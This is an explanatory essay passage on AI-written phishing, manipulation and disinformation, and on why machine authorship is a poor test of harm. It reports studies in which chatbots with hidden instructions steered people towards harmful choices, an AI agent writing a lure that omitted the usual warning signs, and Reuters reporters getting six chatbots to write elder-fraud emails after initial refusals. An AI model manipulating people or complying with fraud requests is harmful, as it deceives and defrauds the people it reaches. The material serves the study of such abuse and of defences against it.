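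Six agents caught every old phishing email and then faced new ones, which a model had written and adapted to the agents' earlier responses. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all the new ones too, but others did much worse. In a further test of nine agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of them. Each figure seems to come from only about a dozen emails, and the researchers scored the actions the agents chose but did not carry them out.

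A model can fail to recognise a phishing email and still do nothing dangerous. On one set of phishing emails, GPT-5.4 treated only 25% as mail to report or ignore, but it chose an unsafe action for just 17%. A developer can add a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the attack by requiring the user's confirmation before an agent releases a password or pays a new account. The agent then doesn't have to identify the architect's email as phishing, because the sender never had the authority to approve the release.

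## Can a filter recognise manipulation by its tactics?

Honest people and fraudsters often make the same requests, so a filter might learn more from how a message presses the reader to comply. Phishing researchers commonly sort this pressure into psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy in Phishing* (Khadka and Ullah, 2024) describes all six as frequent in phishing emails.

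| Principle | What it relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People obey those in charge | "The finance director has approved this payment." |
| Scarcity | People act fast when something is about to run out | "Your mailbox will close at 5 pm today." |
| Liking | People help those they find friendly or similar | "I loved your talk in Leeds. We work on the same problems!" |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | "I've waived your late fee. Could you just confirm your card?" |
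| Social proof | People do what others do | "Most of your colleagues have already filled in this form." |
| Commitment | People stick to what they have already agreed to | "You accepted the new terms in March, so please finish signing up." |

All six lines could appear in honest mail. Scammers also use some of the principles more often than others. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), which coded 200 phishing emails by hand, found authority in 116 of them but social proof in so few that it drew no conclusions about that principle.

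### How software scores persuasion

In their survey of AI-written phishing, Chen and colleagues scored messages with a model built for a different purpose. The model comes from *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies* (Chen and Yang, 2021; a different Chen). Chen and Yang collected about 108,000 requests posted online for charitable loans, personal loans and free pizza. Research assistants labelled the persuasion strategy of each sentence in a small sample. For example, they labelled "Loan expiring today and still needs $650" as scarcity.

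For the remaining requests, the only label was the outcome, such as whether the person got the pizza. The model was trained to separate each sentence into a strategy and its content, rebuild the sentence from those two parts, and predict the outcome from all the sentences together. For a new sentence, it estimates the probability of each strategy, which can serve as a score from 0 to 1.

Chen and Yang chose requests made in good faith, so their model had no examples that could teach it to tell a real deadline from a fake one. The model has eight categories, including politeness and evidence, but none called authority, liking or social proof. Any score for Cialdini's principles therefore depends on how someone matches them to these categories.

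Another method is to have a language-model tool rate how well an email fits a written definition of each principle. *PEEK* (2024) reports using this method on 945 AI-written phishing emails with unusual wording. Of these, 40.9% used five of the six principles, compared with 17.11% of traditional phishing emails. The comparison leaves out honest mail written by AI, which might use just as many principles, so it doesn't show whether a filter could catch AI-written phishing by counting them.

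### When AI writes the harmless mail too

Chen and colleagues included harmless mail by both people and AI. They scored each message for pairs of principles, such as authority with scarcity. Six principles make 21 pairs, counting each principle's pair with itself. The researchers then measured how well each pair separated phishing from harmless mail:

*r* = (chance that the phishing message scores higher) − (chance that the harmless message scores higher)

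Here the two messages are a random phishing message and a random harmless one. An *r* of 0 means the score doesn't help tell them apart, and an *r* of 1 means the phishing message always scores higher.

In human-written mail, every reported pair scored significantly higher in phishing, with *r* between 0.107 and 0.304. Even the best pair was only a modest clue, since an *r* of 0.304 means that a phishing message scores higher than a non-phishing one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

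In AI-written mail, most of that difference disappeared. Only two pairs, authority with liking (0.039) and liking with liking (0.032), still scored significantly higher in phishing. At 0.039, a phishing message scores higher than a harmless one just 52% of the time. Twelve pairs scored significantly higher in harmless mail, and seven showed no significant difference.

To find out why, the researchers calculated how far the median score rose between human-written and AI-written mail, separately for phishing and for harmless messages. They then subtracted one rise from the other:

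κ = (rise in phishing) − (rise in harmless mail)

AI-written phishing scored as more persuasive than human-written phishing, but for most pairs the rise was even larger in harmless mail, so the gap between phishing and harmless mail narrowed. For liking with liking, the median rose by 0.699 in phishing and 0.807 in harmless mail, so κ, the difference between the rises, was −0.108. For authority with reciprocity, the rises were 0.173 and 0.265.

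The following table applies the real rises for liking with liking to invented starting scores.

| | Written by people | Written by AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.200 | 0.899 | 0.699 |
| Harmless mail | 0.080 | 0.887 | 0.807 |

The gap between phishing and harmless mail shrinks from 0.12 to 0.012. If a filter flagged everything above 0.5, it would flag the typical AI-written message and pass the typical human-written one, whether phishing or harmless. A filter built to detect manipulation would then be detecting authorship instead. It might flag the tenant's chatbot-drafted letter to the landlord and pass a suspension scam that a thief typed by hand. Su and colleagues' fake-news detectors developed a similar bias from lopsided training data, but a tactic score could have it without any training on AI text.

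As in the test of ten filters, the human-written and AI-written messages came from different collections, which may explain part of the rise. The scores also do not show that readers find harmless AI-written mail more persuasive, since the model may simply be responding to a chatbot's polite, helpful tone.

High scores for liking were also more common in the phishing that SecureNet missed, but more common in the phishing that XGBoost and Rspamd caught.

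### What the missed phishing lacked

Chen and colleagues also looked for more concrete signs, such as urgent wording and requests to log in. Among AI-written phishing messages that SecureNet caught, they compared those that another filter, PhishingV3, missed with those it also caught. Across the five models whose phishing they compared, urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed messages. References to logins or accounts were 17 to 34 points less common, and requests to submit information 17 to 28 points. Conversational wording made no significant difference.

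PhishingV3 therefore seems to work best on blunt scams. That is useful because blunt scams are common, but an attacker can have a chatbot tone the message down. Chen and colleagues let a language model freely rephrase existing phishing messages, which kept their original purpose. Here too, the versions that filters missed had fewer explicit cues than the versions they caught, with login references 36 to 38 points less common.

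The versions that SecureNet missed scored higher for scarcity even though they contained fewer urgent words. A message can suggest that time is short without them, for instance by mentioning that the old settings will remain available until Friday.

The researchers also tracked softened requests and found that their frequency varied significantly by which model wrote the phishing. Blunt instructions to go to a particular page or link varied too, appearing in 84% of Gemini's phishing and 37% of GPT-5.4's. "You may wish to review your settings" is gentler than "verify now", but both can lead to the same fake login page.

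### What separates manipulation from honest persuasion?

Even a perfect tactic detector could not distinguish an honest appeal from a fraudulent copy of it. Suppose a food bank sends this email: "Forty families left with nothing last night. Give before midnight and a local business will double your donation." A fraudster copies it word for word and changes only the payment link. Both emails use the same tactics, so the detector gives them the same score.

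Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts and the objections to each.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers influences like subliminal advertising but neither email, because readers can think about whether to give. The fraudster's victim may even reason well from a false belief about where the money goes. A looser version covers any influence that isn't rational. That would include the honest appeal, which works partly through pity, and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which according to the encyclopedia are not obviously manipulative.

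A related view is that manipulators hide their influence, or at least their intentions. This separates the two emails well, because the food bank is open about what it wants and the fraudster is not. But most people would call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, and these are often open.

If manipulation is a kind of deception, the copy is manipulative because it lies about who will get the money. The original is not, if the families and the matching donation are real. If the food bank invented the midnight deadline, its email would be manipulative too, which seems right. But this account misses pressure that involves no lies, such as when a charity truthfully describes its work but phones every evening until the donor gives in.

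Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition also counts playing on a person's supposed weakness as manipulation, which can cover the nightly phone calls. Under this definition, whether a message is manipulative depends partly on the reader. The food bank's email may be fine for its general mailing list, but not for a man with dementia whom the charity has singled out because he forgets he has already given three times this week.

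Finally, manipulation might be influence that works against the reader's interest. On a crude reading, both emails would then be manipulative, since the donor and the victim both end up with less money. Anne Barnhill's version also requires that the influence make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be. The copy meets that condition by creating a false belief, while the honest appeal doesn't if its facts are true and the pity is proportionate. But people can also manipulate someone for their own good, for example by playing on a friend's fears to stop her from going back to an abusive partner.

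The deception account gives the most useful answer for these two emails, but a filter can't apply it, or most of the other accounts, from the wording alone. It would need to know who owns the payment page, whether the deadline is real, or who is reading. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation, because they can identify the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that is objectionable. A filter's developer could do the same, since it is easier to check whether a payment page belongs to the food bank than whether an email is "manipulative".

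### Measuring the attempt and the effect

Experimenters face a similar choice between judging the attempt and judging the result. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. They count the attempt as a harm even if it fails, and a bad outcome as a separate harm. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

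The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated their opinion, from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. The researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants, and not to deceive or invent facts with the other half. Everyone then rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

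Another language model searched Gemini's side of the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

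The next table uses the study's raw counts to show the share of people who switched to the side that the cards or Gemini favoured, out of those who began on the opposite side.

| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with a secret goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched on public policy or investments, even though it more than tripled the share of public policy responses that used a manipulative tactic. It did lead more people to switch on supplements, but the researchers hadn't counted tactics in those conversations, so the reason is unclear.

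People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting. Moving towards Gemini's side isn't necessarily harmful either, since good arguments also change minds. For this reason the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

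The study also shows how hard it is to build a reliable tactic detector. The language model that looked for tactics was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on difficult cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with the ordinary raters no better than chance (−0.05) and with the model only slightly better than chance (0.15). A developer can't train a filter to get borderline cases right if people don't agree on the right answers.

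A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that a hidden goal can do harm without any special tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each participant talked to a helpful assistant, to one with the hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or to one with both that goal and a list of psychological tactics.

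In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the assistant that had only a hidden goal, and 41.5% with the one that had a hidden goal and tactics. In the financial dilemmas, the share was about 60% with either manipulative assistant. It was far lower with the helpful assistant, although the paper gives the figure as 35.8% in its summary and 28.3% in its results.

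The assistant with the list of tactics most often tried to make people feel good. It rarely used urgency, which appeared in 3.0% of its financial responses and 0.3% of its emotional ones. In the financial dilemmas, 29% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it much more effective. A filter that looked for tactics would probably also flag the assistant with the list more often, even though the one without it steered people just as well.

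### Lures that apply no pressure

A writer at CyberMaxx, a security company, told an AI agent to research them online and email them to get them talking about their job. About a minute later, an email arrived from "Max Carter", who claimed to be a product researcher running a benchmarking study. It described the writer's career accurately and asked six questions, including where the writer saw "more hype than substance". The email had no link, attachment or deadline, and it said it wasn't asking for confidential information.

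The answers could still show an outsider how the company makes decisions, which would help a fraudster write a convincing invoice later. A persuasion score might pick up reciprocity, because Max Carter offered a summary of the findings in return, but genuine researchers make the same offer. CyberMaxx sells protection against such emails, and the writer knew this one was coming, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often they work. It does show that an AI agent can, without being told to, leave out the warning signs that staff learn to look for.

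In a longer conversation, a scammer can also spread the persuasion out. Chen and colleagues scored AI-written scripts for scam phone calls and found that authority and liking were high from the scammer's first turn. Reciprocity rose from 0.24 in the first turn to 0.61 by the sixth, as the caller began to offer help such as a transfer to a supervisor. A filter that checked only the opening of such a call would miss much of the persuasion. Scarcity scores were fairly low across the AI-written phishing they examined, so a filter that looked only for scarcity tactics such as deadlines might not detect the scam.

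CyberMaxx suggests looking instead for an employee who exchanges several detailed replies with an outside domain that has no history with the company and no customer or supplier record. Max Carter would match this pattern by the third reply. An honest researcher or a new supplier would match it too, so a match is a better reason to find out who Max Carter is than to block the emails.

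## Which harms make no request, or lie in the false authorship itself?

Max Carter's email asked for answers, and most phishing asks for a click, a call or a payment. Some harmful content asks for nothing, so it can't be judged by its request. In other cases the words are harmless and the lie is about who wrote them. Knowing that a machine wrote the content only sometimes exposes these harms.

| Kind of harm | Example | Fact that would expose it |
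|---|---|---|
| False belief | An invented report that a president has bought luxury yachts | Whether it happened, and who runs the site |
| Harm complete on publication | A sexual image of a colleague | Whether the colleague consented |
| False numbers | Fifty bad reviews, all by one rival | How many independent people are speaking |
| Impersonation | A voicemail in a police officer's voice | Whether that officer left it |
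| Broken promise of authorship | An exam essay by a chatbot | Whether the student wrote it |

### Content that aims only at belief

DC Weekly looked like a US news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University, revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a story about President Zelenskyy buying yachts.

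The rest of the site was filler that made it look like a real newspaper. At first the operators copied articles from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and swapped in their own site's name. From 20 September 2023 they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media instead. The date is known because the published text sometimes included the model's notes, such as one about the article's cynical tone towards NATO and the US government.

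*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this switch to compare the same operation with and without AI. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times what it had been in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The range of topics also widened.

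Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site had copied and ten that AI had rewritten. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible with both. They can't rule out that the site's operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people, so AI may not explain the whole increase in output.

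While DC Weekly's operators were copying human journalists, an authorship detector would have passed the site's filler articles, even though the site was already a front. After the operators switched to AI, the detector could have flagged most of the site, including accurate articles, but readers still wouldn't have known whether Zelenskyy had bought any yachts. A reporter could find that out by checking the sale, and could expose the site by trying to find its journalists.

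Machine authorship matters more for pictures than for text. A written report can be accurate whoever wrote it, but a news photograph counts as evidence because a camera recorded the event. If AI generated a supposed photograph of an explosion, the picture is no evidence that anything exploded. A watermark or detector is therefore useful here, though it can't show that a genuine photograph has a false caption.

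### Harm that is complete on publication

Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to make a sexual image of a colleague and posts it in a group chat. The colleague can be hurt even if the others in the chat do nothing, and the image can be humiliating even when everyone knows it is fake.

The deciding fact is consent. A former partner who posts a real intimate photograph without permission does similar harm, yet an authorship test would allow the photograph and flag an AI image that an adult performer had agreed to. AI does change who can become a victim, because the maker needs only an ordinary portrait, not an intimate photograph. That is a good reason to control the tools that make such images, but it doesn't make authorship the right test for the images themselves.

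Software can't determine from an image whether the person in it consented. A platform often learns that consent was missing only when that person complains, after others have seen the image. The platform can then compute a digital fingerprint of the image and block later uploads that match, but a newly generated image of the same person will have a different fingerprint. A stricter site could refuse sexual images unless the uploader shows that everyone in them agreed. This rule would cover both photographs and AI images, but it would create more work for people who share such images legitimately.

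If the maker threatens to publish the image unless the colleague pays, the threat contains a request that a filter could catch, but the image itself still contains none. Text can also do harm without a request, as when somebody posts a person's home address for a hostile crowd to find. The address may be correct, and a human probably typed it.

### When one person poses as many

People reasonably give more weight to a complaint that several strangers make independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a restaurant is bad, and that complaints are twice as common for bad restaurants as for good ones. Five independent complaints multiply the odds by 32 (2⁵), which raises the chance to 89%. If one diner wrote the same five complaints under different names, they count as only one, and the chance is 33%. If a rival wrote the same text and would have done so whatever the food was like, the chance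 stays at 20%.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, documented an early AI version of this deception on Twitter. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT used when refusing requests and bot operators had posted by accident. Most accounts in a sample of the results seemed to belong to people quoting a chatbot. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, and the researchers found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them. They named the network "fox8", after one of the sites.

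Authorship detectors did badly on the fox8 accounts. GPTZero gave their tweets scores near zero, even those in which ChatGPT had identified itself. OpenAI's detector looked better, with an F1 of 0.84 on a test set split evenly between fox8 and human accounts. But when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen", which each scored above the threshold.

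The accounts were easier to recognise as a group. On average, each followed about 13 others in the network, and any two were about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had discussed AI. But the researchers found the network through its operator's mistakes and its shared links, not by searching Twitter for coordination, and they warn that the same signals may not expose other botnets.

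Text detectors have improved greatly since 2023, but short posts such as tweets are still hard for them to classify. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence campaigns on Telegram, points out that these detectors judge individual messages rather than coordination, and that their reliability on short posts in several languages is limited.

### How coordination shows up

According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), software that looks for coordination usually starts by building a network that connects each account to its activities, such as the links it shared. The software can then connect accounts whose activities overlap more than chance would explain.

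Suppose each of 1,000 unrelated accounts has a 1% chance of linking to an obscure website on a given day. About 10 would do so, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If 60 do, the accounts are almost certainly not acting independently. They may still be honest, because a newsletter could have sent 60 genuine fans to the site. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also notes that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation.

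This kind of campaign doesn't need AI. According to *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), coordination can be effective without sophisticated technology, and campaigns have worked with simple text templates. But software can match posts made from the same template, whereas a language model can word every post differently. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts also varied the timing of their posts and imitated the language of real communities.

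Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect this to go much further. They describe "swarms" of AI personas that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. They worry most about the loss of independent judgement. The average of many people's judgements can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if the people judge separately. A swarm could undermine this by faking a consensus that real users then pass on.

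Much of this is a forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues say. Their own example from before generative AI gives reason to be less alarmed. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An operator with more accounts won't necessarily reach more people, let alone persuade them.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated behaviour rather than judge the content of posts, partly so that platforms don't have to decide what is true. Platforms would still have to decide who is acting together, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements also come in sudden bursts. For example, a thousand people may post about a hospital closure on the same evening because they live near the hospital.

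### Fake reviews

A fake review counts one customer who doesn't exist. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for AI's influence on the review site Trustpilot without trying to identify any single AI-written review. They compared the seven days before and after dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience, served as the control group:

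effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

Across 2.8 million reviews, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star reviews fell by nearly half a point. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the effect.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms used the new models to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot might also be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints. Or a better chatbot may simply have helped real, unhappy customers write complaints they had been putting off. The effect is small, and the study can't determine what share of the reviews AI wrote. But it does suggest that a platform can notice a change across many reviews that would be invisible in any one of them. The reviews averaged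 only 33 words, less than half the minimum length for Pangram 3.1.

People can't reliably tell whether a single review is fake. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* by Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), participants told real reviews from AI-written fakes with 50.8% accuracy, and language models did no better. The commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested were far more accurate, even on short reviews, but they detect whether AI wrote a review, not whether the review is honest. A customer might have a chatbot tidy up an honest complaint about a meal, and people wrote fake reviews long before chatbots could. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study which estimated that 10% or more of the product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake.

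They conclude that review sites need to verify purchases. This lets an honest customer post a review written with a chatbot, and blocks a rival who never bought the product, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the review. A rival can still buy the product to attack it, but then has to pay for a purchase for every fake review.

### Is this the person it claims to be?

Police in Florida say scammers cloned the voice of a senior officer in the Osceola County sheriff's office and left a voicemail for a resident. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, describes the voicemail as part of a wave of calls telling people they have missed jury duty or there is a warrant for their arrest. In the same month, Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer on charges of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and presidential staff, according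 to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).

A detector for synthetic voices would help here, as it might have in the Arup fraud. But Cole also mentions reports of the same scam in Georgia and Pennsylvania in which callers sometimes sounded like local officers, with no mention of cloning. A good mimic would get past the detector. Phoning the sheriff's office on its published number would expose the fraud in either case.

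These callers wanted money, so a request test could have caught them too. Other impersonators ask for much less. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) reports that senior national security staff at OpenAI spoke with someone they took for a Ukrainian official about expanding the company's offensive military work. *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that two Russian comedians kept up the act for 17 minutes on a video call. A real Ukrainian official in San Francisco had offered to arrange the meeting, which must have made it look safe.

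The comedians asked the sort of questions a real official would ask. Whether they used AI to disguise themselves hardly matters, because the staff would have given the same answers if the disguise had been convincing for any other reason. During the call, one of the staff mentioned that OpenAI already had a contact in Ukraine's defence ministry. Messaging that contact beforehand might have prevented the deception.

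An impersonator can also do harm without asking for anything. For example, they could use a deepfake of an election official to announce that a polling station had closed, and some voters would stay at home.

### Checking one sender's style

Email's DMARC check confirms the sender's domain but not who typed the message, so a thief writing from a payroll clerk's hijacked mailbox passes the check. Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, proposes checking whether a message reads like the account owner's earlier mail.

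Each employee gets a separate classifier, trained on that employee's real emails and a set of fakes. It uses characteristic short sequences of characters, from up to 1,024 characters of text, to estimate the probability that the employee wrote the email. An email that scores below 0.5 is classed as fake. A simpler version that only counted words illustrates the kind of clues involved. For one employee, "Thanks" and "FYI" were signs of a genuine email, while "Dear" and "Sincerely" were signs of a fake.

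Dube tested the method on emails from two Enron employees. The table shows the results on emails that were not in the classifier's training data.

| Whose mail | What the fakes were | Genuine emails rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | GPT-4 rewrites of the employee's own emails | 2 of 62 | 3 of 86 |
| First employee | Other Enron employees' emails | 2 of 62 | 0 of 86 |
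| First employee | Both of these, plus fraudulent business emails | 3 of 73 | 0 of 205 |
| Second employee | The same mixture | 4 of 73 | 0 of 205 |

This kind of authorship test is more useful because it rejects a human colleague's email as readily as a chatbot's. Training one classifier took 11 minutes on an ordinary computer, so a company could train one for each employee.

The results are promising but come from just two people. In the mixed tests the classifier rejected about 4% to 5% of genuine emails, so someone who sends 40 emails a day would have about two held up. A rejection would work better as a reason to phone the sender when the email also asks for money. The classifier may have learned names and topics as well as style, because different Enron employees wrote about different things.

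Chatbots cause two problems for this method. A thief who controls a mailbox has many examples of its owner's writing and could ask a model to imitate it, and Dube leaves such deliberate imitation to future work. Conversely, an honest employee who asked a chatbot to polish a message could produce something very similar to the "fakes" in the first row of the table, which have the same content as the employee's own emails but the tone of the New York Times. The classifier would probably reject that message.

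### When human authorship is the promise

An essay on the causes of the First World War harms nobody and contains no request. But a student who hands it in for an examination is also claiming to have written it. The examiner uses the essay to judge what the student can do, so an excellent essay written by a chatbot is misleading.

When a student passes off AI writing as their own, an authorship detector tests for the offence itself rather than a weak sign of it. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 97% of the AI essays while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the honest ones. It would flag 97 AI essays and four or five honest ones, so about 4% of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote only 10 of the essays, about a third of the flags would be wrong. Even at 4%, a flag is a reason to talk to the student, not a verdict, and students who use a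 humanizer may avoid being flagged.

The promise is usually that a particular person wrote the text, not just that a human did. A student who pays a graduate to write an essay breaks that promise as badly as one who uses AI, but an AI detector won't catch it. A supervised exam or a few questions about the essay would catch both students. Rules also have to set a limit on help, because detectors can flag writing that AI has only lightly edited.

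Some settings require a human author, though any human would do. A researcher who pays 500 people for their opinions doesn't get those opinions if chatbots fill in the survey. Machine authorship also breaks the promise of a writing competition that excludes AI, or a service that offers lonely people a human pen pal. Because the false authorship is itself the harm in these cases, an authorship test is the right one in principle, however well it works in practice.

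### The argument from scale

AI makes deception cheap, so a rule that holds back machine-written text might prevent harm that would have been too expensive to do by hand. This is a better argument for authorship rules than the claim that AI-written messages are usually harmful. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes the common worry that propagandists could mass-produce text at low cost. DC Weekly's increase in output is some evidence for that worry.

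Suppose, for example, that one in 10,000 recipients of a scam message loses $500, so that each message earns the scammer five cents on average (all figures here are invented). The scam loses money if a person charges $2 to research and write each message, but makes money if a chatbot does it for a tenth of a cent. Each message may be no worse than one a person could have written, but none of them would exist without AI.

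But the scammer still has to deliver 10,000 messages to find one victim, and a platform can limit bulk sending directly. Suppose it cuts off new accounts after ten messages to strangers, and each account costs a dollar to set up. Delivery now costs ten cents a message, and the scam loses money whoever writes the text. The tenant who has a chatbot draft one letter to the landlord never reaches the limit. The limit also covers human workers in a scam centre and a template pasted 10,000 times, which an authorship rule would miss.

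Limits on volume also have gaps. If better targeting raises the success rate to one in 1,000, each message earns 50 cents and the scam becomes profitable again. A fraudster who wants one large bank transfer may need only one email, although a request test can deal with that. Propaganda is harder to deal with because it makes no request and its volume may not look excessive. DC Weekly published 94 articles a day, which would not be unusual for a real news site, and it was already misleading readers before it used AI.

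Swarms provide the best case for considering authorship. If personas vary their timing and wording enough, the older signs of coordination fade, and a shared machine style may be one of the few things left that connects them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that look for accounts posting in sync and also sharing similar AI-written phrasing. Four hundred AI-written reviews of a plumber, from accounts that all opened in the same week, are much stronger evidence of coordination than a single review, though the shared style adds only limited evidence because honest customers use the same few chatbots.

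A platform could also make it harder to run many accounts by asking for proof that a different person runs each one. That person could still use a chatbot as much as they liked. Schroeder and colleagues see promise in this but list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous to speak safely. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, or charging a symbolic fee for each account, which one person would barely notice but an operator with 10,000 personas would have to pay 10,000 times.

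## Can the company whose model writes the text judge its purpose?

When a chatbot drafts an email, the company that runs it knows that a machine wrote the text. The company still has to judge what the email is for, and it may not be able to tell from the words. Suppose a customer asks for this message: "We couldn't process your last payment. Please use the link below to update your card details." A gym could send it to a member whose card has expired, but a thief could also send it to 10,000 strangers with a link to a fake payment page. The two emails differ only in the link and the sender, and the customer can add both after leaving the chatbot.

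### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that phishing emails are "just regular emails". The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model doesn't have when it writes the text. A model that refused to write anything a phisher could use would have to refuse to write emails at all.

They make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so a model that never writes a falsehood could still help. A model asked for an essay on the First World War also cannot know whether the essay is homework.

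Narayanan and Kapoor still want models to refuse some requests. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The two authors originally put non-consensual intimate images in the same category, then corrected themselves, because a model can't know whether the person in the image consented. They still think that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify. One way to express the trade-off is that a company should refuse a type of request when

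chance of misuse × harm that refusing prevents > chance of honest use × cost to an honest user

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for a payment reminder comes from a thief, and that anyone the chatbot refuses spends ten minutes writing the reminder by hand. If the chatbot refused everyone, honest customers would together do 999 times as much extra work as thieves, and the thieves would still have their reminders. The calculation would change for a request to write a different reminder to each of 500 named pensioners, since a thief would struggle to do that by hand and few honest customers would ask for it.

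Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use the text. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. These defences can at least examine the link, although mail gateway filters also make many mistakes.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also support some refusals, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

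### What happens when the purpose is obvious

A company can't blame missing context when a customer openly asks for help with fraud. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that chatbots generally handle requests in three stages. Filters first check the request. If it passes, it goes to the model, which the company has trained to be helpful but to refuse to do harm. More filters check the answer before the user gets it.

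For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, Reuters reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for emails that would defraud older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud clear, but the reporters got all six to comply with little effort. Grok refused one request, then complied with it a few minutes later in a new chat. In another test, ChatGPT and Meta AI changed their answers in the same way, while Claude and Gemini refused every time.

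The reporters and the phishing researcher Fred Heiding then chose the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive people and sent several to each of 108 older volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Chatbots had written all nine emails, so the test shows that such emails can work, but not that they work better than emails written by people.

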